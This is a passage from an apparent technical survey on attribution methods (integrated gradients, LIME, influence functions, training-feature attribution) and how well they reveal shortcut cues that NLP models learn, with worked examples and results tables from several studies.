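In a linear model, this is exactly what the token adds to the output. In a neural network, it estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed constant.

But the slope usually changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both methods give x a score of 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

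Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at m points on a straight line from a baseline b to the input:

score_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ g_i(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With enough points, the scores of all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(b), so each score is that token's share of the difference. The baseline should represent missing information. For text it can be a row of zeros, or the same text with every word replaced by a mask token (which BERT uses in pretraining to hide words) or by a padding token.

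LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does not use gradients, so it works even without access to the model's internals. It has four steps.

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random set of words missing.
2. Record the model's output f(z) for each copy z.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
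4. Fit a linear function g, whose inputs are 1 for each word that is present and 0 for each that is missing, by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

A word's score is its coefficient in g, which estimates how much the word's presence raises the output in similar versions of the text.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Counting how often each word occurred with each label would also have revealed this correlation, but it would not have shown that the classifier used it.

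### Planting a cue to test the scores

Highlights are hard to verify because nobody knows in advance which tokens a model relied on. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of unnatural inputs. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a cue and teaching it to models.

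They used three datasets: SST2, which has extracts from film reviews of about 20 tokens each; IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They enlarged each dataset by 20% by copying some examples, inserting artificial tokens at random positions and setting the label according to the tokens. The cue was a single token, a token that counts only when a second token is present, or a pair whose order determines the label. For the two-token cues, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a model had to learn the combination.

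Next they checked that the models had learned the cue. On test examples that all contained it, the models averaged 99.9% accuracy, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%. The planted tokens therefore determined the answer, and no other words in those examples helped. The models' accuracy on their original task fell by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points.

Finally, they measured each method's precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that were planted. They counted the top token for single-token cues and the top two for the others. The table gives precision in percent for SST2, IMDB and Wikipedia comments, in that order. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes words in sequence. For integrated gradients, the baseline is the mask token for BERT and zeros for the LSTM.

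| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, L2 norm | 99, 99, 99 | 99, 87, 99 | 100, 96, 100 |
| BERT | Gradient, mean | 41, 41, 41 | 44, 38, 45 | 42, 41, 44 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 29, 59, 41 | 58, 35, 43 | 31, 50, 47 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 71, 99, 70 | 58, 64, 50 | 71, 61, 47 |
| BERT | LIME, 3,000 copies | 98, 99, 100 | 88, 77, 59 | 77, 71, 78 |
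| LSTM | Gradient, L2 norm | 95, 100, 37 | 50, 50, 54 | 51, 52, 56 |
| LSTM | Gradient, mean | 28, 25, 59 | 23, 27, 48 | 28, 20, 60 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 100, 100, 100 | 76, 35, 68 | 92, 81, 88 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 100, 100, 100 | 72, 67, 95 | 83, 79, 95 |
| LSTM | LIME, 3,000 copies | 100, 100, 100 | 84, 66, 85 | 85, 80, 66 |

A method that works on one model may not work on another. For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient was clearly the best method, although some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. For the LSTM, it found single-token shortcuts in film reviews but often found only one token of a pair. Gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts for the LSTM but, on average, fewer than half for BERT.

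Several settings failed even on the single-token cue, which any useful method should find:

- The mean of the gradient reached only 41% for BERT and 25–59% for the LSTM.
- Gradient times input reached 29–59% for BERT, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same scores.
- Integrated gradients with a padding baseline, applied to BERT's logits, found 79% of the tokens in SST2 but 28% in IMDB and 36% in the Wikipedia comments.
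- The L2 norm found only 37% of the tokens in the Wikipedia comments for the LSTM.

Settings that are easy to overlook can affect the results. On IMDB, changing the baseline from padding to the mask token raised the precision of integrated gradients for BERT from 28% to 99%. Using 1,000 points between the baseline and the input instead of 100 made little difference. On the Wikipedia comments, LIME found 67% of the single-token shortcuts with 100 perturbed copies of each comment and all of them with 3,000.

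Methods that worked on single tokens also did not always work on pairs. For BERT on IMDB, LIME's precision with the token-in-context cue was 77%, but a reader would have had to go through an average of 97 tokens in its ranking to find both planted ones, compared with two for the L2 norm. LIME often ranked one planted token near the top and the other far down, and a reader who saw only the first would have misunderstood the rule.

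Bastings and colleagues use these results to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who took the mean, found planted single tokens in SST2 only 12–13% of the time. Taking the mean probably explains part of the failure, but it reached 41% in Bastings and colleagues' experiment, so something else must have differed too. That experiment used a single training run per model, and its cues were perfectly reliable, which real cues rarely are.

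### What a highlight leaves out

A method could pass all these tests and still be of little help with an abstract cue. Suppose a model predicts entailment for the HANS pair "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" because of the word overlap. Every shared word contributed, so a correct highlight marks "doctor", "paid" and "actor" in both sentences. A model that understood the sentences would rely on the same words, so the highlight doesn't show that the prediction depended on the match between the sentences.

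A model that uses an abstract cue can produce the same highlights as one that uses granular cues, as an invented example shows. Let p be 1 if the premise contains "cat" and 0 otherwise, and define h the same way for the hypothesis. Model A uses an abstract cue. It outputs p × h, so it responds only when the word is in both sentences. Model B uses two granular cues. It outputs (p + h)/2, so it treats each "cat" as a separate sign of entailment. For a pair with "cat" in both sentences, both models output 1. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives each "cat" a score of 0.5 in both models. LIME gives the same scores if it weights the four combinations of present and missing words equally.

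Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar limit for images. Listing which patches of a picture are present cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because every patch has the sepia tone.

Models A and B do respond differently when words are removed. Removing one "cat" reduces A's output to 0 and B's to 0.5. Some methods use such differences to score pairs of tokens, one from each sentence, or pairs of phrases. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared these pair scores with ordinary highlights in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They used two language models, BERT and BART, on SNLI and on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. When they trained another model to predict the answers of BERT and BART, pairs of phrases helped it the most. Ordinary highlights were better at identifying words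 whose removal changed the prediction.

For the HANS pair, a correct explanation of this kind would link "doctor" with "doctor" and "actor" with "actor", which is much closer to revealing overlap. A reader would still have to see many such explanations and notice that they always link identical words. Sun and colleagues did not plant any shortcuts, so their results do not show how often people would notice one.

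### Reducing an input to a few tokens

Highlights explain one prediction at a time, and a person has to read them and decide which words are suspicious. Haraguchi and colleagues automated both steps for granular cues. Their method first reduces an input to the tokens that seem to support the prediction. It ranks the tokens by integrated gradients, then masks them one at a time, from least to most important, until the predicted label changes. The tokens still visible just before the change and the original predicted label form a pattern. For example, a negative review might reduce to "don't" and "like", with the label "negative".

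The method then tests each pattern on the dataset the model was trained on and on one from another source. A pattern counts as a shortcut if it passes three tests.

- When the model predicts the pattern's label for a familiar example that contains the tokens, the prediction is right more than 70% of the time.
- The model predicts that label for more than 50% of the outside examples that contain the tokens.
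- The model's F1 score on those outside examples is more than 5 points below its F1 score on the outside data as a whole.

The first and third tests follow the usual definition of a shortcut, a rule that works on familiar data but fails elsewhere. The second measures how strongly the pattern correlates with the label. The researchers also required at least 100 outside examples per pattern.

They applied this to a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, using ANLI as the outside data. The model's F1 score on all of ANLI was 77.8. Each pattern below consists of words in the hypothesis.

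| Pattern | Label | Correct when predicted, MNLI | Label predicted, ANLI | Change in F1, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | contradiction | 94.5% | 55.0% | −55.6 |
| "never" | contradiction | 99.3% | 80.3% | −9.0 |
| "soon" | neutral | 100.0% | 64.1% | −6.5 |
| "is" and "always" | neutral | 96.6% | 60.8% | −5.2 |

The result for "not" is by far the most serious. RoBERTa predicted contradiction for 55.0% of the outside examples with "not" in the hypothesis, and its F1 score on them was only about 22. "Never" was more consistently linked to a contradiction prediction but reduced the score much less, so a cue that influences predictions more strongly does not necessarily do more harm. The researchers describe the last two patterns as new discoveries.

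The drop in F1 does not prove that "not" caused the errors, because ANLI is deliberately difficult and its negated sentences may be harder for other reasons. Deleting or replacing "not" would test this more directly. The reduction step is also limited by its reliance on integrated gradients, which missed many planted tokens in the tests on BERT. If the label never changes, the method keeps the last remaining token. It also requires a model with a mask token, which many current language models lack.

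In a second experiment, on tweets and Amazon reviews, nearly all the patterns were words of praise or criticism, such as "Excellent" and "worst". These words are relevant to the task, but the model seems to rely on one of them even when a review is mixed. The method still flags them because its only test is whether a pattern fails on outside data.

Haraguchi and colleagues state that their method is "not compatible with abstract inference patterns". This is because a pattern is a list of tokens. The method might reduce the HANS pair to "doctor" in both sentences, then look for outside pairs with "doctor" in both. It would probably find fewer than 100 and discard the pattern. Even if it kept thousands of patterns like this, none would represent the general rule that the words match.

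### Preferences for certain words and positions

A token can also get a high score for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested this in *Explanation Bias is a Product* by training BERT and ModernBERT on randomly ordered sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. As expected, the models did no better than chance. An unbiased attribution method would give its top score equally often to each position and each kind of token.

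The highlights were not spread evenly across positions and tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an even distribution, the simple gradient's distance from even for position in BERT was 0.39 to 0.53 across three datasets, compared with 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients. With ModernBERT and the punctuation data, the simple gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while integrated gradients was more even across positions but highlighted full stops more than commas. The patterns were too regular across ten training runs per model to be noise, and they depended on the model as well as the method. ModernBERT tended to have weaker position biases and stronger token biases than BERT.

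A model that has learned nothing is an extreme case, because its highest score still has to go to some token. Kamp and colleagues also trained the models to recognise causal statements, and the models did so almost perfectly. Each input contained three sentences, shown in all six possible orders, so a method with no preference for position should choose each position equally often. The preferences were mostly small, although BERT's highlights fell somewhat more often in the last sentence. The methods also marked more punctuation and function words in texts without causal statements, where there was no clear signal.

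The gradient may have done so well for BERT in the experiments by Bastings and colleagues because a planted token that fully determines the label probably outweighs any preference. A weak cue may not. Such preferences also make a full stop or "the" at the top of a ranking poor evidence of a shortcut by itself. For the tweets in DWMW17, the experiment that blanked out "the" gave much better evidence.

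### Scoring the scores

Two common tests of a highlight measure how much the prediction changes after removing the marked tokens or keeping only those tokens. Kamp and colleagues found that both tests gave values close to zero for every method on the random data, so neither revealed the gradient's strong preferences. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, points out that such tests measure different things and are not interchangeable. Another test checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, and integrated gradients passes it by construction.

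A more basic problem is that a word's score may not describe how the model treats normal text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradients describe the effects of tiny changes to an input, which need not predict the effect of removing a word, while methods that remove words give the model inputs unlike its training data.

A method can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. In one recent kind of test, a program keeps each token with a probability equal to the score the method gave it, then checks how much the model's output changes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text. In a text of 50 tokens, a method with an average score of 0.6 keeps about 30 tokens and one with an average of 0.2 keeps about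 10, even if both rank the tokens identically. Huang and Chan corrected for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods had the same average. After this correction, no method was consistently best at choosing which tokens to keep in their tests on Llama and Mistral models.

### Weaker cues and newer models

Planted cues avoid most of these problems because researchers know the right answer, and they have started to use less extreme cues. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) put actors' names into IMDB reviews, pairing one name with praise and another with criticism. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, came to depend on the names even when they appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. It labelled 84% of positive reviews correctly with the original name and 54% with the name paired with criticism.

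The researchers then tested whether attribution scores could distinguish such a name from a random name in the same place. LIME did this better than integrated gradients, as did a new method based on attention heads, the parts of the model that move information from one token to another. The new method finds the heads that push the output most strongly toward a label, then identifies the tokens that their information came from. It distinguished the names about as well as LIME, left a wider gap between their scores, and needed one run of the model instead of 3,000. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by 6 when these heads were disabled, which is good evidence that the heads carried the shortcut.

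Eshuijs and colleagues tested only names. They warn that a model that combines information from a whole sentence may store the result at the final full stop, which their method would then highlight. Abstract cues would be especially likely to cause this error because they depend on many tokens at once.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied words for race, gender and religion as naturally occurring cues in hate speech detection. In each text they replaced the word for a group with one for another group, such as "black" with "white", and measured how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether 16 versions of attribution methods gave the group words higher scores in texts where the replacement changed the probability more. Hiding one token at a time worked best for BERT, and L2 norms worked best for Qwen3-4B, a more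 recent language model. Versions that used the mean did much worse, as they had with planted tokens.

For Qwen3-4B's predictions on texts about race, replacing the racial group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with the higher gradient L2 norms and 0.09 points in the other half. Asking a language model which predictions were biased was less reliable. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions, and replacing the group changed the probability less for those than for the rest.

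The scores were not reliable for comparing models, though. Wang and colleagues tried to pick the fairest of several models by the average score of the group words, but no scoring method consistently did as well as replacing those words in a sample of texts and measuring the effect. Changing a word that is already suspect is more informative than highlighting it, and often takes less computation.

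Highlighting methods still struggle on larger models when the evidence is spread over many tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B by masking the tokens each method ranked highest. All the existing methods did much worse on IMDB, where many words convey the sentiment, than on factual questions. The paper's own method also did best on IMDB, but the experiment did not involve shortcuts.

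Wang and colleagues left out models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Attribution traced these models' predictions mainly to their own intermediate steps rather than to the input words, so highlighting only the input would miss most of what led to the answer.

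## Tracing a prediction back to training examples

Instance attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a prediction, which can suggest where a model picked up a cue. Highlighting the input cannot do this. For example, if a model misjudges a HANS pair and the highest-scoring training examples also have high overlap, there is reason to suspect the overlap cue.

### Influence functions

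The direct way to measure an example's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. This takes a full training run for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the contribution with less computation.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z of a model with parameters θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss R(θ) over n training examples. Now give one training example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The best parameters shift by some amount Δ. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum, which for a small ε means approximately

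HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R. Solving for Δ gives the change in the parameters per unit of extra weight:

Δ/ε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters, and H⁻¹ accounts for how much the other examples resist a move in that direction. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence of z on that loss:

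influence(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Deleting z is the same as setting ε = −1/n, so the test loss should change by −1/n times this influence. If deleting z would raise the loss, z supported the prediction.

A one-parameter model shows how close the estimate comes. It predicts the same number θ for every example, with loss ½(z − θ)², and its training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The best θ is the mean, 4, and H is 1. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the estimated change in θ from deleting it is −6/5 = −1.2. The true change is −1.5, because the mean of the other four numbers is 2.5. For a test value of 2, the estimated change in loss is 2 × (−1.2) = −2.4, and the true change is −1.875. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and it improves as the dataset grows because each example has less weight.

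The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Neural networks meet neither condition. Koh and Liang therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of H, which is called damping. They tested this on an image classifier with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

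The other obstacle is the amount of computation. With n training examples and p parameters, computing and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. BERT's standard version has about 110 million parameters, so p³ alone is over 10²⁴. Koh and Liang avoid building H by approximating the product H⁻¹∇L(z_test) step by step, once per test example. They then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

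In one experiment, they created a spurious correlation between being a child and returning to hospital. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return, using 20,000 patients and 127 features. Only 3 of the 24 children in the data had returned, but the researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the "child" feature. But the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction for one misclassified child as any other patient did. The researchers then calculated how this influence would change if those four patients' features changed, and the results pointed to the "child" feature.

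This was an easy case because only four examples carried the cue. Thousands of SNLI's contradictions contain a negation, and deleting any one would hardly change a prediction, since the rest would still support the same rule. Koh and Liang describe the effect of larger groups as an open question.

### Influence in sentiment analysis and NLI

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied the method to BERT. They trained one model on 10,000 extracts from film reviews and another on 10,000 MNLI pairs labelled as entailment or non-entailment. To save computation, they fine-tuned only the last four of BERT's twelve layers and the final classifier. Even so, scoring all the training examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a GPU.

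They first checked whether the scores were meaningful for a model that breaks the assumptions. For each of 50 film extracts and 30 HANS pairs, they removed a tenth of the training data, retrained the model and measured its confidence in the original prediction. The table gives the average change in confidence, in percentage points, over five random starts.

| Tenth of the training data removed | Sentiment | NLI |
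|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most opposed | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Least influential | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

Removing the most supportive examples clearly had the largest effect, so the scores identify a group of examples that matter. But the test removed 1,000 examples at a time, so it provides little evidence about whether the top five, usually all a person would read, are in the right order.

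The researchers then compared influence with highlighting (gradient times input). If both methods describe the same prediction, deleting the word that most supports it should change the list of influential examples more than deleting an unimportant word. This held for sentiment. When they deleted the most supportive word, 65% of the ten most influential examples stayed on the list, compared with 84% for a word with a middling score and 76% for the word that most opposed the prediction. For NLI, the corresponding figures were 46%, 79% and 33%, so deleting the opposing word changed the list most.

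A second comparison showed the same contrast. Training examples that contained the most supportive word tended to have more influence in sentiment analysis but not in NLI. Han and colleagues suggest that single words explain sentiment fairly well, while NLI depends on interactions between words. The highlights may also contribute to the difference, because Bastings and colleagues found that gradient times input is unreliable for BERT.

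Influential training examples can reveal an abstract cue that highlights miss. For the HANS pair "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager", one of the most supportive training examples had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Both examples are unrelated to the HANS pair in topic, but like it, each has a premise and hypothesis that share words.

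### Measuring overlap in the influential examples

Han and colleagues turned this observation into a number. If a model relies on overlap, the examples that strongly support a prediction and those that strongly oppose it should both have high overlap, while examples with little influence should not. A graph of overlap against influence would then be U-shaped. For each test pair, they fitted the curve

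overlap = a·s² + b·s + c,

where s is a training example's influence in standard deviations from the average. A large positive a means a pronounced U. They did the same for negation.

| Test pairs | a for overlap (× 10⁻³) | a for negation (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted entailment | 3.28 | not reported |
| HANS, predicted non-entailment | 3.30 | not reported |
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.65 | not reported |
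| HANS, true entailments | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same entailments with a negated hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

If overlap runs from 0 to 1 and we ignore the linear term, a value of 3.3 × 10⁻³ means that an example five standard deviations from the average has about 8 percentage points more overlap than an average one. The figure for ordinary MNLI pairs is a fifth as large. Han and colleagues conclude that the model relies less on overlap in natural text. This agrees with Joshi and colleagues' later finding that models do much better on ordinary high-overlap pairs than on HANS. Adding "not" to the hypothesis weakened the overlap pattern and partly replaced it with a negation pattern, as if the two cues were competing.

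Han and colleagues warn that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it. The main alternative explanation is that training examples tend to have more influence on test inputs they resemble. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so the curve could be steeper on HANS whether or not overlap decides the answer. The first two rows of the table fit this explanation, because the coefficient is almost the same when the model predicts entailment, as the overlap rule would, and when it predicts non-entailment. Han and colleagues instead take the near-equal coefficients as a sign that the model still registers the overlap when it decides against entailment, but their data cannot show which explanation is right.

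The measurement also requires a formula for the cue. It can test a suspicion about overlap, but someone has to have the suspicion first.

### Scoring words inside the training examples

Reading whole training examples is slow, and a reader has to guess what made each one influential. Training-feature attribution (TFA), which Pezeshkpour and colleagues introduced, scores the tokens inside those examples. In its basic form, it takes the gradient of an example's influence with respect to the embeddings of the example's own tokens:

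∇ₓ influence(z, z_test), where x is the text of the training example z.

A large value for a token means that a small change to it would change the example's influence on the test prediction. The same calculation pointed to the "child" feature in the hospital data.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect validation examples, preferably difficult ones that the model gets wrong.
2. For each of them, find the most influential training examples and score the tokens inside.
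3. For granular cues, count which tokens come out on top most often. For abstract cues, read the training examples with the important tokens highlighted and look for a common pattern.
4. Change the suspected cue in the validation examples and check whether the predictions change.

An influence function is only one way to choose the training examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared RIF, a version of influence that gives less weight to examples with a large effect on every prediction, with EUC, which selects the examples whose internal representations in the model are closest to that of the test input. They computed RIF's gradients only for BERT's last layer to reduce computation.

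The plain gradient (G) or integrated gradients (IG) then scores the tokens. A third option, LR, skips the token scores and trains a logistic regression to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential ones by their words. The words with the largest weights are the suspected shortcut cues.

### Detection rates

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested these combinations on one known cue of each kind. The granular cue was the rating in IMDB reviews. For each of 100 reviews with a rating, a method succeeded if its top five tokens included a number from 1 to 10. The abstract cue was lexical overlap. A model trained on 10,000 MNLI examples had wrongly labeled some HANS pairs as entailment. For these pairs, TFA succeeded if the top token in the training example occurred in both that example's premise and its hypothesis.

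| Method | IMDB ratings (%) | HANS overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| PMI | 20.0 | not applicable |
| z-test | 0.0 | not applicable |
| Gradient on the input | 64.0 | not applicable |
| Integrated gradients on the input | 78.0 | not applicable |
| RIF alone | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| EUC + G | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| EUC + IG | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| EUC + LR | 99.0 | not reported |
| RIF + G | 98.0 | 37.9 |
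| RIF + IG | 78.0 | 39.5 |
| RIF + LR | 48.0 | not reported |

The best TFA variant found the rating almost every time, while the best method of highlighting the input found it 78% of the time. But EUC with integrated gradients, the best variant on HANS, was the second worst of the six on IMDB, where it did worse than highlighting the input alone. Someone looking for an unknown cue would not know which variant to choose. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used RIF with the plain gradient, the weakest TFA variant on HANS, for their remaining case studies, including the abstract one on BoolQ.

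The PMI and z-test figures are not comparable with the others because both methods produce one list for the whole dataset, whereas TFA started from reviews that all contained a rating.

The HANS score is only a proxy for finding the overlap cue. It comes from a program that checked whether one token occurred in both sentences, not from a person who looked at a highlighted example and recognised the pattern. We would expect a shared token if the cue were present, but a shared token is not the cue itself.

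A high score may also come from how the training examples are selected rather than how their tokens are highlighted. When the researchers used RIF without token scores, treating every token in a training example as equally important, it scored 32.0%. Adding token scores raised this only to 37.9% or 39.5%. They report no such baseline for EUC. If EUC tends to select training pairs with high overlap because the HANS pairs also have it, a random token from the selected pairs would often appear in both sentences, and part of EUC's 80.9% would not come from the highlighting.

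### Cues that are missing from the test input

TFA has an advantage when the cue is in the training data but not in the misclassified input. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep and left the pictures of cows alone. The model learned to use the square, so it often labeled sheep without one as cows. When the researchers highlighted the important parts of such a test picture, the highlight covered the sheep because there was no square. The most influential training pictures showed sheep with a red square, and TFA highlighted the square.

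Bacha and George also checked the scores by intervention. They took influential pictures from a held-out set, kept 20% of the pixels and trained the model for one step on the result. Keeping the pixels with the highest scores lowered the loss on the test picture by 0.078 on average, while keeping random pixels raised it by 0.083. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking heatmap, but a red square in a fixed place is a very granular cue, and Bacha and George leave higher-level concepts to future work.

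In text, the hate speech tweets in DWMW17 gave a similar result. Highlighting the misclassified tweets themselves produced the list ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&". TFA produced "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Only the TFA list includes "white", the token that changed the most predictions when the researchers blanked it out. When they read the influential tweets without highlights, they noticed nothing unusual.

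### The need for revealing examples

Every method in this family starts from particular predictions, so the validation set limits what these methods can find. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this the biggest caveat. All their IMDB test reviews had ratings and all their HANS pairs had full overlap, so someone had already identified each cue and collected examples of it.

Ordinary errors are sometimes enough, as they were for the tweets, where the researchers had no list of suspect tokens and knew only that such classifiers tend to rate African American English as toxic. But a validation set from the same source as the training data contains few errors caused by a shortcut.

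BoolQ is the only case where the researchers noticed a new abstract pattern by reading influential examples, and that pattern may not be a shortcut.

### A test with users

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing to find cues that the researchers had planted in IMDB reviews. There were three kinds:

- one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", which the researchers inserted into positive reviews;
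- one of six common first names, which replaced the names in positive reviews;
- male pronouns in positive reviews and female ones in negative reviews, with the other pronouns changed to "they", "them" or "their".

Each student did three tasks, each with a different method and a different kind of cue. In each task, the student saw ten reviews the model had misclassified, with an explanation of each prediction, and could also type in new texts to see how the model labeled them.

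| Explanation | Cues identified | Texts tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples (RIF) | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted input (IG) | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| TFA (RIF + G) | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Influential examples without highlights were nearly useless, and most students gave up on them early. The gap between highlighting and TFA is less certain. Each method had only nine trials, and random assignment could have given one method more of the easier cues. Students also tried more texts with TFA, so some of its advantage may come from the extra experimenting, though good suggestions may have encouraged them to experiment.

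All the planted cues were granular, and the researchers had told the students that an artifact was a correlation between the label and the presence or absence of specific words. The study therefore did not test whether people can recognise an abstract cue, such as overlap, from a heatmap.

### Attribution for large language models

More recent research has applied training-data attribution to much larger models. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) traced text from Llama 3 8B back to 99,642 passages of 512 tokens each. *dattri-LLM* (2026), an attribution library, is on average 3.2 times faster than the fastest earlier libraries. Attribution can handle many fine-tuning datasets, but the Llama experiment covered only about 51 million tokens, and pretraining can use trillions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a model with built-in attribution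 to its training data, but explicitly does not claim to estimate causal influence at pretraining scale.

Researchers have also become more careful about testing influence scores. A common test is the linear datamodeling score, which *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies to GPT-2. The paper uses models trained on 100 subsets, each with half of the training text. For each subset, the test adds up the estimated influences of the passages in it, then checks whether the totals rank the subsets in the same order as the actual losses. The test measures the influence of groups instead of single examples, which matters for a cue that thousands of examples share. But if the halves are random, each contains about half of the examples with any common cue, so the score hardly tests the effect of removing them all.

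Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions can find the training sentences responsible for a prediction. They trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as reflexive pronouns. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, so the removed sentences had to be responsible. Then they counted how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential were among those removed. To isolate the property, they ranked each sentence by how much more it influenced a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", than an incorrect one, "The boy hurt herself".

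With the largest corpus, 5.6 billion tokens, the results of the best of three approximations varied widely by property. Up to 86% of the top ten examples had the property for sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 51% for certain questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and only 30% for reflexive pronouns. BM25, an ordinary word-matching search method, scored 100% on the reflexives. So when particular words identify the relevant data, a word search can do better than an influence function with a tiny fraction of the computation.

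The other influential sentences were often indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". A reader who saw such examples would have trouble telling a missed cue from indirect evidence for the same rule.

Facts were harder still to trace. For "Paris is the capital of France", the researchers expected the influential sentences to mention both names. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ten examples mentioned both names in a fact, and 66% mentioned just one. This is partly because single mentions are much more common in the corpus, and partly because Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted the scores for gradient size, which favors very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Even so, when a cue depends on two words together, the highest scores can go to examples with only one of them.

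### Disagreement between methods

Gaps like the large one between RIF and EUC on HANS also occur in models other than BERT. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some methods use gradients, as influence functions do, and others use the model's internal states, a separate embedding model or shared words. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings had almost no correlation.

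The researchers also tried an easier task, using one method's scores to predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. For methods of different types, it exceeded 65% only when pairing word matching with embeddings.

Disagreement between methods does not show which one is right, and Schoenegger and Roth did not test that. They found that BM25 often chose examples that shared only a stock phrase from the prompt template, while methods based on gradients or embeddings often chose examples with a similar structure and few shared words, which are the kind a researcher needs when looking for abstract cues. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods on practical tasks such as filtering toxic data and tracing facts, and found that none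 was best on every task. A researcher who uses TFA on a current model therefore has to select examples with more than one method, and should treat a pattern that appears with only one of them as a hypothesis to test.

Many such tests check whether attribution helps to choose better training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive use is explanation, since the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

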